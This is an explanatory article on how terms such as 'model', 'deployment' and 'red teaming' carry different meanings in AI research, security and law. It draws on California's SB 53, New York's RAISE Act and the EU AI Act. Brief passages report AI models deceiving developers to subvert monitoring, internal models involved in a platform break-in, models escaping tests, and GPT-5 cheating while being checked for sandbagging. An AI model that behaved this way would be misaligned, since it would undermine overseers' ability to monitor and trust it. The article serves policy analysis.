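# Overloaded technical terms in communication between AI researchers and policymakers

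## How one word comes to carry several technical meanings

Researchers, engineers, lawyers and officials who work on artificial intelligence share many words that have more than one technical meaning. A term is overloaded when it has two or more established technical meanings and someone uses it without saying which one they mean. Overloading differs from vagueness because each meaning may be exact. Often at least one profession uses the word as a term of art, with a fixed meaning special to that profession. In contract law, for instance, "consideration" means the thing of value that each side gives rather than thoughtfulness.

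Readers from different fields could all accept the sentence "the model was evaluated for safety before deployment" in a company's announcement of a new chatbot, yet come away with different beliefs about what the company had done. A machine learning researcher would probably picture a trained network, a set of test questions and a score for how often the network gave a harmful answer. A security engineer would want to know who the testers were, what resources they had, and whether they tried to steal the network's files or trick the chatbot into helping a criminal. A lawyer would notice that the evaluator isn't named, and would ask which rules governed the evaluation and whether "deployment" included the months when the company's own staff were already using the chatbot.

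Much of the argument over such words concerns four documents:

- The EU AI Act (2024) is the European Union's general law on AI, with duties that depend on how risky a system is and on who builds or uses it.
- SB 53 is a California law, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), under which developers of the largest models must publish their risk procedures and report serious incidents.
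- The RAISE Act is New York's close counterpart, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) records.
- The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by 16 companies, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024.

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has copies of the California law (*California SB 53*, 2025) and the Seoul text (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

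### Why the professions define words differently

Researchers define words so that they can measure things, and the resulting definitions can be far from the everyday meanings. Cooper, Lee and colleagues explain in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) that machine learning researchers use "memorization" for a model's capacity to generate outputs that closely resemble items in its training data, and have defined it precisely enough to quantify. An image generator that imitates a painter's style without reproducing any painting has not memorized anything in this sense, though the painter may well say it has.

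Security engineers need a definition that names an asset, meaning the thing worth protecting, and an adversary, meaning whoever might want it, since a lock that stops a burglar may not stop an employee with a key. The security clause of California's SB 53 covers both, where a requirement only to keep models "secure" would have given engineers little to work with. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The asset is the weights, and the possible adversaries include the company's own staff.

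Lawyers define a word to settle who owes a duty. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) argues that a legal definition must therefore let an official or judge without technical training decide from the text alone what falls inside it. In SB 53, for example, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than a stated amount of computation, and a "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Both must publish a short report when they deploy a new frontier model, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework. Two companies could therefore train identical networks and owe the public different disclosures. The definition is sensible in law because a court can check revenue against the accounts and the legislature wanted to spare smaller firms, but it looks like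 a bad definition to a researcher because revenue is not a property of a network.

Legislators also leave many words undefined. American judges then often turn to the rule that words take their ordinary meaning unless the context shows a technical sense. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) quotes this rule from Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner's 2012 treatise on interpretation. A court may therefore give a word its ordinary meaning even if a researcher who advised on the bill had the technical sense in mind.

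### The 2023 workshop on generative AI and law

In July 2023 a group of computer scientists and lawyers met in Honolulu, alongside a large machine learning conference, to discuss what generative AI meant for American law. About forty of them spent the second day in roundtable talks. In their report, Cooper and colleagues are unusually frank about how often the participants misunderstood one another.

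Everyone expected trouble with "privacy". Computer scientists frequently mean differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation barely depends on whether any one person's record is in the data. Formally, let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

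Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The designer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, including one person's data can make any given result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. An engineer can prove that a program meets this condition.

Privacy law protects a wider and less precisely defined set of interests than differential privacy does. Lawyers ask which social norms apply in a setting and what people could reasonably expect there. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has lost no privacy, but it may be a violation if an employer learns of it. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent every use of data that people resent. A differentially private health survey can still show that smokers get a certain disease more often, and an insurer can use that finding against a smoker who never took part. When the US Census adopted differential privacy,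 critics asked whether its definition matched the census's broader privacy goals.

The two communities at the workshop generally knew that they meant different things by "privacy", and read each other's work with that in mind. The harmful misunderstandings came from words that nobody had thought to question, such as "pre-training". Technologists used it for an early, general-purpose phase of training, while the legal scholars took it for a stage of data preparation before any training starts. That is a serious mistake for anyone considering a copyright case, because it implies that books and web pages are used before the model starts learning, when the model does much of its learning from them during pre-training.

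The confusion over "harms" was the reverse, because many technologists used the word for bad outcomes in general and did not know that it is a specific and consequential concept in law. In one exchange, computing experts with a background in privacy asked whether a convincing fake of an intimate act was a privacy violation, since the injury closely resembles that of a true revelation. Defamation lawyers answered that a court would probably not recognise a privacy harm, though the victim could sue for defamation or for false light, a claim against publicity that misrepresents someone. Everyone agreed that the victim was hurt, but they disagreed about which legal category the injury belonged to.

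The report is the participants' own account of one meeting and doesn't count the misunderstandings, so it cannot establish how common they are elsewhere. But the participants had met in order to understand each other, and they still reached common meanings "often only after many false starts". People in a hurried committee hearing are unlikely to do better. The contrast between "privacy" and "pre-training" also suggests that a well-known ambiguity may cause less trouble than one nobody has noticed.

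### Model, system, training and fine-tuning

AI developers now usually use "model" to mean a trained network. It consists of an architecture, which is the layout of the calculations, and a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the calculations use. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

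Developers generally train language models in stages. Pre-training uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and costs so much that a developer does it only once or a few times. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as court documents or sample conversations. Both stages are training, and Cooper and colleagues call the division between them an artefact of developers' choices. They point out that one company may fine-tune a model that another has already fine-tuned. SB 53 does not require drawing the line, because its computation threshold applies to the original training run and all later fine-tuning combined.

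An AI system is the larger thing that people use. Sun and colleagues propose that it consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it in 2023. On their account, the model includes the weights but not a user's question, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, or a database that the software searches for relevant documents. Filters that block certain requests and limits on how many requests a user may send are also choices about the system.

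The distinction between a model and a system matters when a regulator has to order a remedy. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, citing the personal data that OpenAI had collected to train GPT-3.5. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may already have been embedded in the model, which this remedy did not change because it applied to the system. The distinction can also determine who is held responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than attributing the output to the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited it.

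### From paper to statute

A technical word often travels from a research paper into company policy, from there into a declaration at an international summit, and at last into a statute. "Safety" has made the whole journey. In 2016 a group of prominent researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about machine learning systems that behave in ways their designers did not intend. The journalist Karen Hao, in Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words* (2024), describes what came next. Companies announced that they were investing in AI safety, and a public that worried about privacy and bias assumed that the money covered those things too. The paper's statement of its own scope had dropped out. (Some writers think such slippage is useful to those who commit it; *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) coins the word "glosslighting" for it.)

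At the Seoul summit, 16 companies had to agree on one text, and the result was imprecise. They promised to publish safety frameworks "focused on severe risks", with each company setting its own thresholds for intolerable risk. They used "models or systems" as if the two terms were interchangeable, and they did not define "deploy".

California's legislators then made the promise a legal duty. SB 53 opens with a finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law also brought back exact definitions, though for legal purposes. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four kinds of event, most of which involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A cleaning robot knocking over a vase, a running example in the 2016 paper, falls well outside this definition.

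Hao fears that the industry's definitions will end up in the rules meant to restrain it. Keller (2024) similarly complains in *Beyond the Buzz* that congressional hearings and United Nations meetings have adopted the language of the loudest voices. SB 53 only partly supports these concerns, because the legislature adopted the companies' own practice of publishing frameworks but wrote its own definition of which incidents count.

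The word "model" acquired its technical meanings in several steps, which Sun and colleagues traced by comparing definitions across more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. In the 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a model is a program's knowledge of how the world works. It is used to predict what an action would lead to, and another part of the program picks the action. In 2019 an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adapted this scheme. It defined a model as an "actionable representation" of a system's surroundings and used a separate term, "operational logic", for whatever turns inputs into outputs. When the OECD simplified the scheme in 2022, it replaced "operational logic" with "AI model" in the diagram, but its written definition still described a model as a representation.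 In a single 2024 memorandum, the OECD described a model as a component, a representation and an input-output function, and acknowledged that the word has different interpretations.

The distinction between the part of an AI system that depicts the world and the part that acts on it had therefore disappeared. This mattered little for the OECD, because its memorandum was not binding and expressly left liability aside. It was a bigger problem for the EU AI Act, which had to give model providers and system providers separate duties. The Act followed the OECD closely in defining "AI system", but it defined "general-purpose AI model" without clearly defining "AI model". Loose drafting only partly explains the confusion, because the technology had also changed. Large language models are named after language modelling, the statistical prediction of text, but they now carry out tasks and make decisions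 themselves, so the textbook definition of a model fits them badly.

California's SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. That is nearly the OECD's 2024 definition of an AI *system*. Elsewhere in the same law, "model" must mean something narrower, because the law makes an exception for some harms that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", which makes little sense if the model already includes that software. New York's legislators copied both the definition and the exception, as the bill text from the New York State Senate shows.

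The slip is probably harmless for most purposes, because the duties depend on how much computation went into training, and the network is the part that developers train. But it could matter if a disaster began in the software around the network, with a tool that carried out commands the network had never issued. The definition could count that tool as part of the model, while the exception treats it as other software. The developer could then argue that the risk was never a "catastrophic risk" under the law.

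## Deployment: internal use, release and placing on the market

When a company says it tested a model "before deployment", the value of that statement depends on what the company counts as deployment. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. A test in the fifth month would have come before deployment if the word means public release, but months after it if the word means any use, including internal use. Both meanings are well established, and European and American legislators have added several more.

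### Engineers and governance researchers

Software engineers deploy a program when they set it running where people or other programs will rely on it. Until then it is in development, and its makers run it only to test it. A model that drafts replies for its developer's own accounts department is deployed in this sense, because the department relies on it.

AI governance researchers kept this meaning and divided it by who has access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) defined "internal deployment" as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Apollo Research, the AI safety group that published the paper, has since restated the definition to cover models as well as systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, also treats internal use as one form of deployment, the other being external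 deployment to the public or to private customers.

The researchers wanted a separate category for a practical reason. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give their own staff versions of a model with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. An internal model may also read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. An official who hears that a model is "not yet deployed" may therefore assume that nobody is using it, even though this is when it has the most access.

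Even within this research literature, definitions of internal deployment differ. Under the definition by Stix and colleagues, a model stops being internally deployed once anyone outside the company can use it. The 2025 definition by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, which Pistillo quotes, allows a few outside experts to have access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drop the requirement of exclusive access. They count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside its developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. They reason that a company may sell a coding model to the public and also use it to rewrite the software that trains its successor. The second use is just as risky after the sale as before it, but under a definition that requires exclusive access, it would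 stop counting as internal deployment on the day of release.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research service. The definition excludes cases where the developer provides the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. A company therefore has not deployed a model if it only lends it to an outside laboratory for testing, or if only its own employees use it, even if thousands do.

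The legislature dealt with those employees by naming internal use separately. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which would be an odd list if "deployment" already included use. Kwon and Casper trace four duties that apply to large developers:

- Their published safety framework must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
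- They must review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Any report of a critical safety incident must note whether internal use was involved.
- Every quarter they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of risk from internal use.

A critical safety incident can also happen without any deployment in the statutory sense. One of the four kinds of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer then has 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

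The public gets less information than the state does. A developer must publish a report about a new model only when it deploys the model, so a model that never leaves the company never needs one. The law also doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether it refers to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it, how deeply it is built into other software or how far the company relies on its output. If twenty researchers leave a model running every night to write training code, this is a small trial by headcount but might be the company's largest use of AI by volume of work.

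New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that safety frameworks address "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", and they find the same duty to file confidential quarterly summaries. According to Kwon and Casper, "deploy" again means making a model available to a third party, and "extensively" is again undefined. They also point out differences. The New York law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", where "operating" could include a model that only staff use. Large developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. They must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

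A federal bill from September 2025 illustrates the problem with defining deployment narrowly without separate rules for internal use. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced systems to give the government code, training data and model weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying, and it defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that a company with an internal system could violate the duty to cooperate for years without triggering the ban.

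### The terms of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not define "deployment", though the word appears, apparently in the engineers' sense, in its definition of an AI system, which may "exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The duties it imposes depend instead on two defined actions, placing on the market and putting into service, and two defined roles, provider and deployer. The July 2026 revision left all four definitions unchanged, as shown by the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

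A company places a system or a general-purpose AI model on the market when it first makes that system or model available on the EU market. (A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots.) Making available means supplying for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment, so a free preview can count. Because only the first supply matters, a model is placed on the market once.

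"Putting into service" applies to systems. It means supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A hospital group that builds a scheduling system for its own wards puts that system into service even though it never sells a copy.

"Deployer" is the term most likely to mislead an engineer. The Act defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. If a software firm launches a diagnostic tool and a hospital buys and uses it, the hospital is the deployer and the firm is the provider. An engineer would say that the firm deployed the tool, and might therefore think the deployer's duties fall on the firm. A company that builds a system and also uses it can be both provider and deployer.

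Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing on the market. The definitions largely explain this difference, since people use systems rather than bare models. A model can still be traded by itself, for instance when one company licenses weights to another that will build a product with them.

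Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and explain them.) Pistillo speculates that the legislators may therefore have seen no need to write about putting models into service. This account also fits the Act's origins in European product-safety law, where "putting into service" extends the rules beyond a product's supply to its first use.

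### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

Unlike California's law, the AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use of frontier models. Pistillo, who works for Apollo Research, argues from four parts of Article 2 that the Act still covers such use.

His most direct argument relies on the phrase "for own use". He reads "supply" as making something available, and points out that the definition of an AI system makes no distinction between users inside and outside the provider. A developer that gives its Paris office a new coding assistant would therefore have put a system into service, and the system's intended purpose would be the job the developer built it to do. This reading stays close to the text, and Kwon and Casper also adopt it, though they call the boundaries untested. It remains unclear what "in the Union" means for a tool that runs on American servers.

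Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing a system on the market. The Commission's Blue Guide to product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and another EU regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. On that reading, a company that gives a system to its staff has made it available in the course of a commercial activity. Pistillo has doubts about this reading, with good reason, because people do not ordinarily say that a firm has put a tool on the market when only the firm uses it, and the reading would erase most of the difference between the two defined acts.

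Article 2(1)(b) also covers deployers established or located in the Union. If "deployer" simply means "user", an American company whose engineers in Dublin use its internal assistant may be a deployer there, wherever it built the assistant. Article 2(1)(c) extends to providers and deployers outside the Union when people in the Union use a system's output. For example, a model in California might design an experiment that the company's researchers in Munich then carry out.

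These arguments concern whether the Act applies to AI systems. Its heaviest duties for systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk, which an ordinary coding assistant probably isn't. The duties aimed at large-scale dangers from the most capable models fall on providers of general-purpose models. The main practical question, which these arguments leave open, is therefore whether a model that only staff use counts as placed on the market.

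A company could answer no by pointing to Article 2(1)(a), which covers general-purpose models only when their providers place them on the market. Article 3(63) helps the company, because its definition of such models leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Pistillo's best reply goes through the system around the model:

1. The models that frontier companies use internally are usually general-purpose ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.
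2. To do useful work, such a model needs tools, permissions and an interface, and together these make it part of a system.
3. When staff begin using that system for its intended purpose, the company has put it into service.
4. Under Recital 97, the company has then placed the model on the market as well.

On this reading, the Act would leave out only a model that nobody has built into a working system. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

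The fourth step is the most open to challenge because it depends on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice accepts that a recital can "cast light on" a rule, but does not let one override an article. Pistillo relies on this principle when he rejects a reading of Recital 109 that would widen the exemption for research. By the same principle, a company's lawyers could argue that Article 3(9) requires a model to be made available on the Union market and that a recital cannot remove this requirement.

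The next objection rests on Article 2(6), which exempts a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically developed" it and put it into service. A company might claim this exemption for a model that helps its researchers design the next one. Pistillo replies that "specifically" and "sole" make the exemption narrow, and that Recital 25 keeps other systems used for research within the Act. The recital also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. To clarify this distinction, he uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research is work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product research.

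He takes two tests from this, scale and purpose. "Model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault, would pass both. Work on using the company's chips more efficiently would fail the test of purpose. Pistillo concedes that neither test is reliable. The paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors, so scientific research can be large in scale, and research done out of curiosity may become the basis of the next commercial model. The EU's data protection regulation also makes his case harder, because it counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific, and a company would surely cite that definition before the one for chemicals.

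Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. A company could argue that everything before public release is development. Pistillo answers that the clause describes the time before *any* deployment, so the exemption ends when staff start using the system. This answer depends on his first argument, because it works only if a company's own use counts as putting into service. It also leaves open how much of the training process the exemption covers.

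### The Commission's position

Another sentence of Recital 97, which Pistillo gives only in a footnote, limits his conclusion more than any of these objections. Under that sentence, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

The European Commission counts some internal use of a general-purpose AI model as placing it on the market. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market, which the law firm Freshfields lists. Most are familiar kinds of release, such as a download, a cloud service or a mobile app, but the last is use for internal processes. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this use counts if the processes either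 are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union.

A model that ranks a company's European employees for promotion would probably meet the test because it affects their rights. Models used for AI research are harder to classify. If a model writes much of the code in a product that the company sells, its work is difficult to call inessential. If it only suggests experiments for a successor that may never be finished, the company can argue that the work serves no third party yet and that human researchers could do it more slowly. "Essential" leaves much the same uncertainty in European law as "extensively" does in California's. The Commission's guidance also does not bind the courts.

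Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models became an urgent question in 2026, after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, Andrš (2026) concluded in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts questioning how far the EU's powers reach when models escape from tests.

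The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and it made its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI companies as the first test of enforcement.

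### One model with several deployment dates

Suppose that in 2027, with the New York law also in force, a large developer finishes a new frontier model. Its staff in San Francisco, New York and Dublin begin using it in February as part of an internal coding system. In March the company sends it to a government institute for safety testing. In April it offers a limited preview to selected businesses, some of them in the EU, and in June it puts the model on general sale.

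| Definition | When the model was deployed | What begins then |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | February | No legal duty |
| Stix and colleagues | February, as internal deployment; access is no longer exclusive from March | No legal duty |
| Charnock and colleagues | February, and still internally deployed after June if staff use it for privileged tasks | No legal duty; they propose regular reports |
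| California: "deploy" | April, or June if the preview was mainly for evaluation | Public report on the new model |
| California: internal use | Not "deployed", but the internal-use rules apply from February | Quarterly summaries cover the model; review of risk assessments if use is extensive |
| New York | As in California | Similar duties, with registration due before development in the state and 72 hours to report incidents |
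| EU: putting a system into service | February, on Pistillo's reading | Duties for systems, which are heaviest for high-risk ones |
| EU: deployer | The developer is a deployer from February; business customers become deployers when they start using it | Duties for users, mainly of high-risk systems |
| EU: placing a model on the market | February, on Pistillo's reading or if the internal use meets the Commission's test; otherwise April | Duties for general-purpose models |

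The start of general sale in June has almost no legal effect in this example, although it is the date most customers would give. The March test also matters little, because California law expressly excludes it and a company that lends a model to a public institute for testing is hardly supplying it commercially.

April is the date most open to argument in California. The company could tell its preview customers that it wants their feedback, then claim that the preview's primary purpose was evaluation. That claim would be weak if the customers were using the model for their ordinary work, and stronger if they were running tests the company had designed. A label such as "preview" does not determine the preview's primary purpose, though labels can also cause disputes, as when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental".

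In the EU, the choice between February and April matters most for a model that its developer never sells. If the developer intends to sell the model, the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before the model reaches the market, so the assessment covers February even if the company did not place the model on the market until April. If the developer never sells it, the Commission's test or Pistillo's reading may be the only way to bring the model under these duties.

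### Gaps in oversight and proposals for disclosure

A regulator would need more than a clear definition to know what a company is running. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator can demand documents about an internal model but must first know that there is something to ask about. Users, journalists and outside researchers produce evidence about a model only once it is public. New York's register identifies the companies but not their internal models. The quarterly reports in both states are summaries, and neither law provides a way to check them against the underlying test results. In the EU, signatories of the Code owe a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's procedures.

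Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and then trains further, or connects to new tools, every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, though the developer judged each change too small to disclose. They argue that laws that depend on a moment of deployment are poorly suited to such a system, because it may move from experiment to everyday work without a clear starting point.

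This last claim is a little too strong, since a company can choose to create a starting point. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Claude Mythos Preview model before making it widely available to staff. The law could require such a checkpoint, although the checkpoint would not capture later changes.

Kwon and Casper consider making duties depend on what a system does. For example, duties could apply when a company relies on the system for consequential work, when the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. This would avoid arguments over the word "deployment", but regulators would still depend on companies to describe their systems truthfully. A limit on the total computation used to run a model would be easier to check but cruder, since a lightly used model can be more dangerous than a heavily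 used one.

Charnock and colleagues address a more immediate omission, which is that the laws require reports about internal use without specifying what information the reports should contain. They propose disclosures about capabilities, uses, safeguards and internal governance, and give priority to four questions that they think would burden companies least:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
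- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the software that trains its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in use. The answers could help competitors copy a company's methods or help attackers evade its safeguards, so Charnock and colleagues would publish only a general or redacted version and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. This addresses much of the concern about disclosure, but not a company's fear that the regulator will react badly to the report.

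They also accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal-use risk across several companies. SB 53 does not require outside evaluation of this kind, so a California developer can decline to repeat the exercise.

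## Evaluation: benchmarks, red teaming, audits and legal conformity

People use "evaluation" for anything from testing an AI model with questions for an afternoon to a legal procedure that ends with a conformity mark on the product. These activities differ in what the evaluator examines and in what a reader may conclude from the result.

| Activity | What goes in | What comes out | What it can show |
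|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A model, a fixed set of tasks and a marking scheme | A score | How well the model did on those tasks under those conditions |
| Dangerous-capability test | A model, usually with tools and often without its safeguards, and a risky task | A finding on how far the model got | That the model can do the task; failure is weaker evidence that it can't |
| Red teaming | A plan, an organisation or a model, and people who attack it | A list of weaknesses | That those weaknesses exist, but not that there are no others |
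| Formal security evaluation | A product, its design documents and a written list of security claims | A laboratory report and, if the product passes, a certificate | That the product met those claims against the listed threats |
| Audit | Records, practices or outputs, and criteria to compare them with | An opinion or a set of findings | Whether they matched the criteria in the period examined |
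| Conformity assessment | A product, its documentation and the legal requirements | A declaration or certificate that the product needs before sale | That someone has taken legal responsibility for its compliance |

### Benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests

A benchmark score depends on the answer key as well as the model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close check of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. In 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or made no physical sense. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score only about 84%. The researchers had picked questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

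An employer also can't tell from a high score whether a model is good enough for a particular job. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two ranked highest on its index of model capabilities. None met its standard for an employee, Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

Dangerous-capability tests assess what harm a model could do, either through misuse or on its own. For example, a tester might tell a model to break into a simulated company network. If the model succeeds, this shows it can break into networks of that kind. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester may have given the model poor instructions or too few tools, or the model may have held back on purpose.

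METR had to consider this last possibility when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, before the model's public release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped to show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many instances of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The evaluation therefore relied partly on OpenAI's own statements, which a score alone would not reveal.

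### Red teaming in three professions

Red teaming began as a military practice. In Cold War exercises, American planners had a "red" team play the Soviet side against a "blue" team. Armed forces now also use the term for a group assigned to argue against a commander's plan, which may not involve computers at all.

In cybersecurity, a red team is a group of authorised attackers who try to reach a chosen target inside an organisation's real network, such as the payroll database. The defenders often don't know that the exercise is under way, so it also tests whether they notice and how they respond. Written rules of engagement state which machines the team may attack and when it must stop.

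AI developers mostly use "red teaming" to mean attempts to make a model misbehave. People or other programs write inputs meant to draw out content the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, defined AI red teaming as a structured search for flaws, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer.

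When a company says it "red-teamed" its model, it may mean only that it paid contractors to type prompts into a chat window. A bank's head of security might think it means that someone tried to steal the model's weights from the company's servers, but even excellent prompt testing may reveal nothing about the security of those servers.

### Security certificates and audits

Security engineers also use a much more formal kind of evaluation under Common Criteria, an international standard for judging the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer first writes a "security target", which lists what the product protects, which threats it faces and how it counters them. An accredited laboratory then studies the design and tests the product against that document. If the product passes, a certification body, usually a government agency, issues a certificate. The standard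 defines seven assurance levels, which mainly indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product.

Even this certificate covers only the threats on the list. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a fourth-level certificate for Windows 2000, against requirements that assumed users were not hostile. A buyer who knew only the level could easily have thought the certificate covered determined attackers from the internet. A general-purpose AI model would be even harder to certify this way, because nobody can write down everything it should and should not do.

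An audit compares something with a stated criterion. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules, and an AI auditor could similarly check whether a company followed its own safety framework. But New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent "bias audit", which consists largely of calculating how often a tool selects applicants of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish poor figures and keep using the tool. (Researchers also speak of alignment audits, in which they search a model for hidden aims.)

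### Model evaluation and conformity assessment in the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose *models* that the Act classes as having systemic risk. They must perform "model evaluation" with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, to identify and reduce systemic risks, and they must document their findings. The article sets no passing score, and the evaluation does not lead to a certificate.

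Article 43 deals with high-risk *systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider of such a system will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Usually, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

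For most of the high-risk uses that the EU AI Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the "conformity assessment" itself, although the phrase may suggest a visit from an inspector. An independent organisation, known as a notified body, takes part in the assessment of some biometric systems, while products such as medical devices follow the procedures of their own sector. Self-assessment under Article 43 carries more legal weight than an ordinary company test because the provider takes formal responsibility for the result and the authorities can demand the documentation.

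Suppose a developer publishes excellent results from its Article 55 evaluation, and a software firm then builds the model into a tool that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The firm could include the developer's results in its file as evidence. But because the developer tested the model without knowing anything about the hospital, the firm would still have to assess the tool, including the instructions it gives the model and how nurses can overrule it.

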